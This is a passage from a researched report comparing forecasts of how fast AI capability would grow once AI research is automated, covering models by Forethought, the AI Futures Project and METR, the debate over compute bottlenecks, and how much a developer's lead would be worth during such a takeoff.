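| Distance to the limit, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-labour exponent ($p$) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

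The initial speed-up is how many times faster software improves once the AI researchers start work, and all estimates of it are informed guesses because nobody has ever had such a workforce. Five human researchers directly estimated the speed-up for AI progress as a whole at between 2 and 20, with a geometric mean of 5, which means 10 for software alone if software accounts for half of all progress. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, their answers implied 28. The equations above give 15, because thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, and thinking thirty times faster multiplies it by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. Speed helps more than numbers because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Forethought chose a median of 8, lower than most of these estimates, because weaker AI will already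 have found many of the easy improvements.

The estimate of $r$ starts from better data, but adjustments then nearly triple it. Epoch AI found that in computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought doubles this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and a more capable researcher is worth more than an additional one. Counting improvements made after the main training run raises the estimate to 4.

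Three corrections then lower $r$. Computing power for experiments has grown every year so far but stays fixed in the model, which lowers $r$ to 3. Growing hardware has also let researchers work at new scales, where nobody had yet looked for easy improvements. An estimate that allows for this has efficiency doubling every 16 months instead of every 9, and multiplying $r$ by 9/16 lowers it to 1.7. Finally, researchers will use up some of the remaining improvements before AI takes over their work. Forethought assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limit, so each order of magnitude of progress lowers $r$ by 0.17, and about three of them by 2030 bring it to 1.2.

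The estimate of $r$ nearly triples and then falls by more than two-thirds, ending just above the threshold for accelerating progress. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects these large changes and implies about a 58% chance that progress accelerates at first. A separate estimate, which counts only gains in how efficiently AI runs and not gains in capability, puts $r$ between 1 and 2.

The distance to the limit is the most speculative input. Forethought supposes that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes $10^{28}$ FLOP, and that a human brain uses $10^{24}$ FLOP to learn over a lifetime. On those figures, the AI would learn about four orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person, with a range of two to six. Davidson's $10^{36}$ FLOP isn't comparable, because it was the amount needed to automate all cognitive work with 2020 algorithms.

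Human learning is not at the limit either. A brain has perhaps $10^{14}$ synapses but takes in only about $10^9$ pieces of data in thirty years, far fewer than AI developers would use for a model of that size. Correcting this could make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, freedom from the physical constraints on brains 3 to 100, and several other sources smaller amounts. Together these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought cuts the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some gains may be counted twice. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first such AI. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude equals about a year of progress at that rate. The list includes no reason why better teaching material should add at most a factor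 of 300 rather than 3,000, but a higher limit would matter mainly for the most extreme outcomes.

The parallel-labour exponent is the product of 0.6 for duplicated work and 0.5 for labour's share in research.

### One run at the median values

In the model, one doubling of software is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. Training efficiency doubles about every six months, counting later adjustments to the models. Better training also raises capability, so Forethought treats this as a doubling of software every three months, or four a year. Software provides half of recent progress and additional computing power the other half, so matching one year of overall progress with software alone takes two years of software progress, or eight doublings. Three years of overall progress take 24 doublings, ten years take 80, and reaching a limit 11 years away takes 88.

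With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes three months divided by eight, or about 11 days. At $r = 1.2$ and $p = 0.3$, the next takes $2^{-0.05}$ times as long, about 3% less. After every doubling $r$ falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014. Repeating these steps in the published pseudocode gives the following path:

| Software doublings | Equivalent years of recent progress | Months since the start | Days for the next doubling |
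|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 16 | 2 | 5.0 | 9 |
| 24 | 3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 32 | 4 | 10.3 | 14 |
| 40 | 5 | 15.1 | 27 |
| 48 | 6 | 26.4 | 79 |

Three years of progress take a little over seven months. Progress is fastest after 15 doublings, when $r$ drops below 1. After about 29 months, software doubles every three months, as it did before the explosion. The run does not reach ten years of progress in any practical length of time.

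At these values, nearly all the compression comes from the initial jump in pace, and the feedback loop adds little. If the pace stayed at eight times the old one, 24 doublings would take nine months, and acceleration shortens that by less than two months. With an initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8, the same progress takes almost two and a half years, and with 32 it takes less than two months. A forecast of three years' progress in one therefore depends mostly on the guesses about the initial jump.

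The value of $r$ matters more for later progress. If it is 2.4 and the other inputs stay at their medians, three years' worth of progress takes just over three months and ten years' worth takes about half a year, because progress keeps accelerating through more than fifty doublings. If it is 0.6, progress slows from the start, but the first year still brings about 12 doublings, equal to a year and a half of progress at recent rates. So AI can improve unusually fast for a time even without an explosion in the strict sense.

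### The odds, and what three years of progress would mean

Across the random draws, the simulations give these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the first column to 60% and 20% and warns against treating even those figures as exact. Ten years of progress in one year requires both a distant limit on software improvement and returns that stay high until software gets near that limit. Thirty years of progress in one year would require about thirty orders of magnitude of improvement, or a fundamentally new way of building AI that the model doesn't include.

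Two variants change the set-up. In one, developers spend some of each software gain on shortening training runs, because a run of several months would otherwise delay everything else. This barely changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of making three years of progress in one year is then 59%, and the chance of making ten years of progress in one rises to 32%. Forethought attributes the increase to its choice of inputs for this variant, which starts earlier, when $r$ is higher and the limit is further off.

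The model probably underestimates the pace in one respect, because companies would keep buying chips during the explosion. But it may overestimate the pace by assuming that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past, even though developers may have to use much of their computing power to generate good training data.

Three years of progress is roughly what separated GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent, from the first ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from o3, which works through hard problems in mathematics and programming. This time, progress would start from AI that matches top human experts at every part of AI research. Six years of progress would be a millionfold increase in effective compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that this could turn 30,000 automated researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million that think four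 times faster than the original ones. Each would be further above the best human expert in ability, by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

### Models that start from other milestones

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, reaches a similar pace by a different method. Its supplement *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human but much faster and more cheaply, while people still choose the experiments. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job, then a vastly better researcher, and finally superintelligence. For each gap between these stages, the supplement estimates how long human researchers would take to cross it with no help from AI and no increase in training compute. It then simulates how much AI would shorten these times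 by speeding up the research.

Going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take people about four years, though there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. With AI's help it takes about four months, because the coder speeds up research fivefold and the researcher 25-fold. The next two gaps would take people 19 and 95 years, but they take four and five months because AI by then speeds up research 250-fold and eventually 2,000-fold. In total, more than a century of human research fits into about 13 months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 80% interval for the human time needed to cross the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than this median forecast.

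Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have since replaced this forecast with a more detailed one, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It also runs from the automation of coding to superintelligence, but it includes growth in computing power and separately models research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, more coding labour helps less and less, because there isn't enough computing power to run all the experiments. Further acceleration then depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's inputs, taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate in 38% of simulations. In the median simulation, if only taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last.

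The new model therefore predicts a slower takeoff. It gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland's own forecast raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and producing chips. In 2026 the AI Futures Project added the time it takes to train a new AI system before a software improvement can have any effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It also clarified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible. It recommends slower progress than that, and in its scenario *AI 2040* the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

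A much simpler model covers the years before any of this. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026 by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. The share $f$ of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log(CS) - \log E)\big)$$

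In the model, the share of AI research that AI can do, $f$, rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute grows. Effective compute combines computing power and software efficiency. One parameter sets how much of it AI needs to do half the research, and another sets how quickly automation follows capability. Automation makes research labour $1/(1-f)$ times as productive, the smallest gain that Davidson's formula allows. In the model, $f$ is between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and reaches 99% in 2032 in the median simulation.

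By a rough calculation, going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires about two million times more effective compute when the share and the speed of automation are in the middle of their assumed ranges. In the model, effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year, and at that rate two-millionfold growth takes nearly six years. The model also assumes that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. This assumption is deliberately cautious, and it rules out the kind of explosion Forethought describes. METR therefore presents the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, with takeoff afterwards possibly faster than the model implies. In most simulations, research output still grows at least 300-fold by 2035.

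The models' durations in the table differ so much largely because they cover different intervals. For example, the three-year median in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy is for the economy as a whole.

| Model | Interval | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | Median about 3 years |
| METR, 2026 | 25–50% of AI research automated to 99% | About 6½ years |
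| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Median about 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Automated coder to superintelligence | Under 1 year: 30%; under 3 years: 60% (Lifland) |
| Forethought, 2025 | Full automation of AI research to 3 years' further progress | Under 1 year: about 60%; under 4 months: about 40% |

### Two stages on one timeline

These intervals describe a takeoff that begins with a few years of partial automation, followed by a much faster period that may last only months.

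In the first stage, AI does a growing share of research and other cognitive work while people do the rest. Davidson's own median estimate for AI research to go from 20% to 100% automated is five years. METR's model predicts a longer transition, even though it starts with more of the work already automated. The AI Futures Project's recent figures suggest a shorter one, at least for coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubled the speed of programmers at the leading companies by mid-2026, that the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mark full automation of coding. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the speed-up in mid-2026 was only 1.04-fold, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same trend takes nearly four years.

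The second stage begins when AI can do every part of AI research without people. When AI does 90% of the tasks and people must still do the rest, labour becomes at most ten times as productive, however many AI workers the company runs. Automating the remaining tasks removes that ceiling, and the supply of chips for experiments becomes the main limit on research. In Forethought's median run, AI then makes three years of progress in about seven months. In the median forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in a little over a year.

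One can't simply add the two durations, because Davidson's three years already include the start of the acceleration. A year before full automation, software in his simulations doubles every ten weeks, or about every five weeks in Forethought's units. Forethought's run starts with a doubling time of 11 days. If AI research is also easier to automate than other work, as Davidson expects, the second stage could begin before the three years are over, when AI is already far better than people at AI research but can't yet do every other job.

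The boundary will be less abrupt than in Forethought's main model, where the whole speed-up arrives at once. The second stage may also last for years. In Forethought's model, there is about a 40% chance that three years' worth of progress takes more than one year, and Lifland gives the same chance that superintelligence comes more than three years after automated coding. Under the central estimates, however, Davidson's first stage covers about four orders of magnitude of effective compute in three years, while Forethought's second stage covers the equivalent of three more orders of magnitude in seven months, about four times as fast. Most of the time in such a takeoff passes while people are still needed for part of the AI research, but a large part of the gain in capability comes after they no longer are.

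## What could make takeoff much faster or slower than the models predict?

The short second stage in these forecasts depends on AI researchers being able to make up for a shortage of chips, and on capability rising smoothly as effective compute grows. If AI researchers can't make up for the shortage, the months after full automation of AI research could turn into years. If capability rises in jumps instead, AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability with hardly any takeoff in between.

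### How far researchers can replace experiments

If an AI company gained 100 times as much research labour overnight but no more chips, the new researchers could think up ideas and write code straight away, but they would have to test everything on the existing computers. How much they would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, $\sigma$. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will use $\sigma$% more computing per researcher. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input caps what the company can achieve.

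A two-input version of the function that Davidson applied to tasks in 2023 puts numbers on the example:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is computing power for experiments and $L$ is research labour. All three equal 1 before the new labour arrives, and $K$ stays at 1 afterwards.

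| Elasticity ($\sigma$) | $\rho$ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35 | 3,200 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.71, the company's software improves about four times as fast as before, and more or better researchers could not make it improve much more than five and a half times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, which Forethought used in its model of the explosion, the software improves ten times as fast and the possible speedup has no limit. The table shows only the immediate gains.

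Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised the objection about chips in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input, but Erdil and Barnett doubt that research effort is the only input. Of the software fields that Epoch has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they borrowed a 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argue that at that value an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient. That is less than about a year's worth of progress at recent rates, whereas Forethought's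 median run covers more than four years' worth in its first year.

They do not show how they derived the limit of one order of magnitude, and they describe all their evidence as low quality. They also cite the fact that software libraries and coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. That evidence is now dated, because coding agents have become far more capable since.

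Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepts that an elasticity of about 0.7 would rule out a very fast explosion, because of the ceiling, but he doubts that a figure from manufacturing applies. Economists' estimates of $\rho$ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the present pace. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and is sceptical of ceilings below 30. Unlimited researchers could shrink experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of the software and choose much better ideas to test, and the managers of a washing-machine factory have no comparable options.

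He also gives reasons to distrust the estimates. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Most are also short-run, and over longer periods firms reorganise production around whatever has become abundant, which weakens the bottleneck. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research this way in days or weeks.

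These points make the manufacturing figure a weak guide, but they don't show that the true elasticity is high. He also argues that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves, and that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs would then grow during an explosion and raise the ceiling, which could overturn the objection altogether.

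Davidson settles on a $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0, and believes the difference between those two values matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but it seems to matter much earlier. In Forethought's scenario, AI multiplies research labour by 900 at the start, and the formula then gives a thirtyfold speed-up at $\rho = 0$ but only a tenfold one at −0.2. Davidson's overall estimate, which allows for a bottleneck, is a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. Greenblatt gave a somewhat higher estimate in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, but for the looser question of whether a software explosion is feasible at all.

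### What the companies' spending reveals

A few months later, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing use for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data have 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

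Over that decade computing became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this means the two are strong substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew over that period. If a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the largest model, the relevant input is the number of such experiments, and their price has risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu control for the size of training runs, the estimate falls to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers perfect complements. For the company with 100 times the labour, the first estimate implies progress about 35 times as fast, and the second implies no gain.

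Their model of algorithmic progress shows why this matters beyond the initial gain:

$$\dot A = \theta\, A^{\phi}\, F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of algorithms, $F$ combines computing power and labour as in the example, and $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. As algorithms improve, proportional improvements get easier if $\phi$ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1. With an elasticity above 1, progress explodes if $\phi + \lambda$ exceeds 1, and earlier evidence leaves open whether it does. With an elasticity below 1, extra labour can only raise $F$ to its ceiling, so $\phi$ alone must exceed 1 for progress to explode. But if $\phi$ exceeded 1, a constant team of human researchers could also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

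The second specification conflicts with Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute. It assumes that better software makes the largest training run and the experiments more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson anticipated this argument and answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the world has been able to run fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs have outgrown the supply of chips. If experiments and researchers were perfect complements, the larger staffs of those years could not have made up for the lost experiments. The sustained progress therefore counts against an elasticity near zero, though Davidson gives no figures for the decline in experiments.

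Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are weak evidence. They had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant and puts the same series on both sides of the second regression. Epoch AI later cast doubt on the ratio by estimating that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio was constant, but could distort both estimates if it changed over the decade. The first estimate also drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculate the price of computing differently. They present the results with caution and propose experiments inside companies.

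*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab, in which Josephson and his colleagues found that the improvements that help most at large scale were the ones that took the most compute to find and validate. This favours the second specification. A reader's comment on the piece disputes the inference. The three largest advances it discusses include the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and researchers first found all three in experiments that would take about an hour on one modern chip, about seven orders of magnitude less compute than a frontier training run. An explosion depends on whether researchers can predict from small tests which ideas will work at scale, even if the full benefit only appears there.

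In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill approach the question through the returns to software research, $r$. Their simplest case sets the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour at 1, so limited computing puts no ceiling on progress. Computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending at AI companies, which leaves labour a weight of one third. If only labour grows, $r$ is therefore a third of what it would be if both inputs grew together. Before this correction, OpenAI's growth since late 2022 gives an $r$ of just under 1, and estimates based on the number of published papers are above 1. The correction brings all of them below 1.

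Ho and Whitfill count only gains in training efficiency, leaving out the further gains that raise Forethought's $r$. They consider all such estimates weak, including their own. Ideas spread to AI companies from universities, whose research effort nobody has measured well. If total effort has grown more slowly than effort at the companies, the true returns are higher than the estimates. The standard model also has no firm limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

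Later work has not settled the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models in more detail how AI replaces research labour, separating gains in research per chip from reductions in the share of tasks that only people can do. But it leaves limits on training and experimental compute to future research.

### A large speed-up without an explosion

People on both sides of this dispute often merge two claims. The first is that automating AI research would make progress much faster, and the second is that progress would then keep accelerating, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good went straight from the first to the second in 1965, when he argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

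*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automatable AI research from self-sustaining acceleration. It defines AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers for the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress speeds up as AI improves, even if the number of human researchers and the supply of training compute stay the same. Automation may not lead to acceleration if the returns to research are too low.

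Forethought's equations can produce fast early progress without an explosion. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill, instead of Forethought's one half, and nothing else changes, the median $r$ falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the parallel-labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.2. With $r$ below 1, there is no explosion. But if AI still makes software progress eight times as fast at the start, the first year brings about 20 doublings, or nearly two and a half years of progress at recent rates. The original values give a little under twice as much.

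The initial speed-up depends on the same weight, so it would probably shrink too. The equations that gave a speed-up of 15 now give about 6. If Forethought's chosen figure of 8 falls in the same proportion, the first year brings about 1.3 years of progress. New chips, which the calculation leaves out, have supplied half of recent progress and might add another half a year's worth. AI would then advance at nearly twice its recent pace, far short of an explosion. A moderate change in one uncertain parameter thus stretches the second stage from months to years.

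Acceleration could also begin and then run out. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and give an example with two algorithms whose computing costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If two parts of the work cost the same at first and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Other gains have a natural limit, since a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can only become twice as efficient. AI is expected to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

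AI may also improve rapidly at mathematics, programming and optimising algorithms but slowly at work where success is harder to measure. Progress inside AI companies would then be a poor guide to progress elsewhere, and Davidson's two endpoints, which cover all cognitive work, could be further apart than he thinks.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects this sort of friction to keep progress roughly linear. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI already improves AI, but believes much of the gain is lost along the way. Agents can optimise a single measure, whereas a leading model has to be good on many at once, and most of the effort goes into getting the last few per cent without damaging other abilities. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and a few people can direct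 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. People also still decide which projects get the expensive computing time.

Two of these frictions come from human supervision, so they could lengthen the first stage, but they give little reason to expect a slow second stage, when AI no longer needs human supervisors. Lambert answers that AI managers will run short of good tasks too. That is plausible for copies of one model, but he doesn't measure how soon it would happen.

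Erdil and Barnett instead dispute the order of events. They argue that a research job requires so many different skills that AI able to do all of it could already do most other jobs. For example, they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 typical tasks. This example is weaker evidence about AI research, which needs no tissue samples and little laboratory equipment. If they are still right, automation would disrupt the wider economy before the second stage begins, and AI research would speed up later than Davidson expects.

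### The feedback that researchers could measure in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough work at AI companies for economists to ask whether the feedback loop had already become self-sustaining. Cunningham, who works at METR, and eight colleagues express the condition as a product of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\frac{g_A}{g_R}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\text{effect of capability on research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{effect of algorithms on capability}} > 1$$

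Each round of AI improvement brings a larger one if the product of three terms is above 1. The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. The third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

For the first term, they take efficiency and research effort to each triple every year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of effective compute has raised the score of new models by about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research effort must also double for the next doubling of efficiency to come just as quickly. Each of the 4.5 points must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

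There is almost no data on the second term. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. At the end, Anthropic's own staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the required 15%.

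They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. Productivity at particular tasks also tends to rise more than research output, because labour is only one of the inputs to research. But they also believe the effect has been growing, and an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average nearly 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

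The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every source of improvement is counted. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for identifying what companies would need to measure than as evidence that no acceleration has begun.

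The companies have published several other signs of automation, and nearly all of them are self-reported:

| Measure | Finding | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of technical workers using AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | The workers, in a METR survey |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff using Claude | About 4 times as high | The staff, in Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview |
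| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Choices between possible next steps in AI research | Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute spent running AI for internal coding | 100-fold growth in six months | OpenAI |

These five figures measure different things, and none directly measures whether algorithms are improving faster than before. More lines of code don't mean proportionally more discoveries, and a company may run many more coding agents because they have become cheaper as well as more valuable. OpenAI gave a growth rate but not the starting share, so we can't tell how much of its research budget now goes to AI labour. The figures do show AI doing a rapidly growing part of the work, which is evidence for the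 first stage, but a self-sustaining acceleration would need further evidence.

The same distinction applies to forecasts. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast about automation, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. In a 2025 METR study about the pace of progress, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 8%.

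The supply of chips could make takeoff faster or slower than the models predict. Cunningham and colleagues also model a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. The world's AI computing capacity already doubles about every seven months, so the stock of chips would grow during a software explosion that lasted a year. But if experiments limit progress, a second stage could hardly go faster than companies can build data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

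### A jump that the models cannot represent

Each of these calculations treats capability as a smooth function of its inputs. The record so far supports this, since scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky still expects a jump. One reason, from a 2008 essay that Lambert quotes, is that an AI able to redesign its own way of thinking would improve its ability to make further improvements. Human researchers have never been able to do this to themselves. In *AGI Ruin* he adds two examples. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself, so the limits of human knowledge did not hold it back. Human technology also developed very quickly compared with the evolution of the human brain.

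The first reason concerns the strength of a feedback loop already in the models. An AI that improves its own thinking has a high $r$, and if $r is high enough, Forethought's model also predicts very short takeoffs. AlphaZero is a less general example than it seems, because every game of Go ends in a clear result that is very easy to check. Games are among the tasks where Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow acceleration, while messier work lags behind. Christiano answered the argument from evolution in his 2018 post on takeoff speeds. He argued that natural selection was not optimizing for technology, so easy improvements could go unmade for a long time, whereas AI companies want useful abilities and adopt each small improvement as soon as it is profitable.

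Davidson also allows for a jump in his own estimate, though not in his model. He and Yudkowsky differ mostly in what they take as the normal case. Davidson starts from measured trends and treats a jump as an exception to them. Yudkowsky thinks the few known cases in which a general or self-taught intelligence appeared are better evidence than trends in systems that lack the decisive ability. A smooth trend in a combined index can't settle this, because one important ability could arrive suddenly without moving the index much.

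Cunningham and colleagues describe how a jump could happen without a mysterious threshold. An AI that only optimises benchmarks could discover how to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Narrow progress would then quickly become broad. Lambert doubts that automated research will produce such discoveries, because current agents are good at improving known methods but have not shown that they can find new ones. If an agent did make such a discovery while AI could still do only a fifth of cognitive work, most of the three years that Davidson expects between partial and full automation could disappear.

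## Is one decisive act still possible, or still needed, if takeoff lasts a few years?

If most of the gain in capability comes within months of the full automation of AI research, a developer with an ordinary lead could briefly gain a very large advantage. Even if it could then stop everyone else, it might not need to.

### What a lead is worth

How far ahead a developer is depends on its lead in time and on the speed of progress. At today's pace, a developer with a three-month lead has AI that is three months of progress better than its rival's. At ten times that pace, the same three months are worth 30 months of progress. If the rival follows exactly the same path with a delay of $\tau$, then

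$$\text{lead in progress at time } t = \int_{t-\tau}^{t} v(s)\,ds$$

where $v$ is the pace of progress relative to today's. The advantage takes time to build up. A leader whose research has just become ten times faster is still only three months of progress ahead, and it gains the full 30 months only after three months at the new speed.

Leads in AI have been short so far. Epoch AI tracked which released model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days. The seventeen models that have led since then did so for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. Companies' leads lasted longer than this median suggests, because any rise in the top score counts as a change of leader, even when a company overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was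 ahead for at least 194 days in a row.

Other gaps are longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up once it was no longer significantly worse. If it has to score higher outright, the gap is six months. The true gap may be wider still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months as of October 2026.

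The table applies these leads to Forethought's median run, in which software at first improves eight times as fast as before and the acceleration later fades. The calculation assumes the rival follows the same path, neither side gets more chips, and nothing leaks.

| Lead | In time | At its largest, in progress at recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of Epoch's index | 7 weeks | 8 months |
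| The example above | 3 months | 16 months |
| Closed models over open ones | 4 months | 21 months |
| American models over Chinese ones | 7 months | Almost 3 years |
| GPT-4 over its first successor | Almost 12 months | Over 4 years |

These advantages don't last. With a three-month lead, the leader is furthest ahead about half a year after AI takes over its research. Its advantage falls to a year of progress by month ten and to seven or eight months of progress by month fifteen, because the leader has slowed down while the rival is still catching up.

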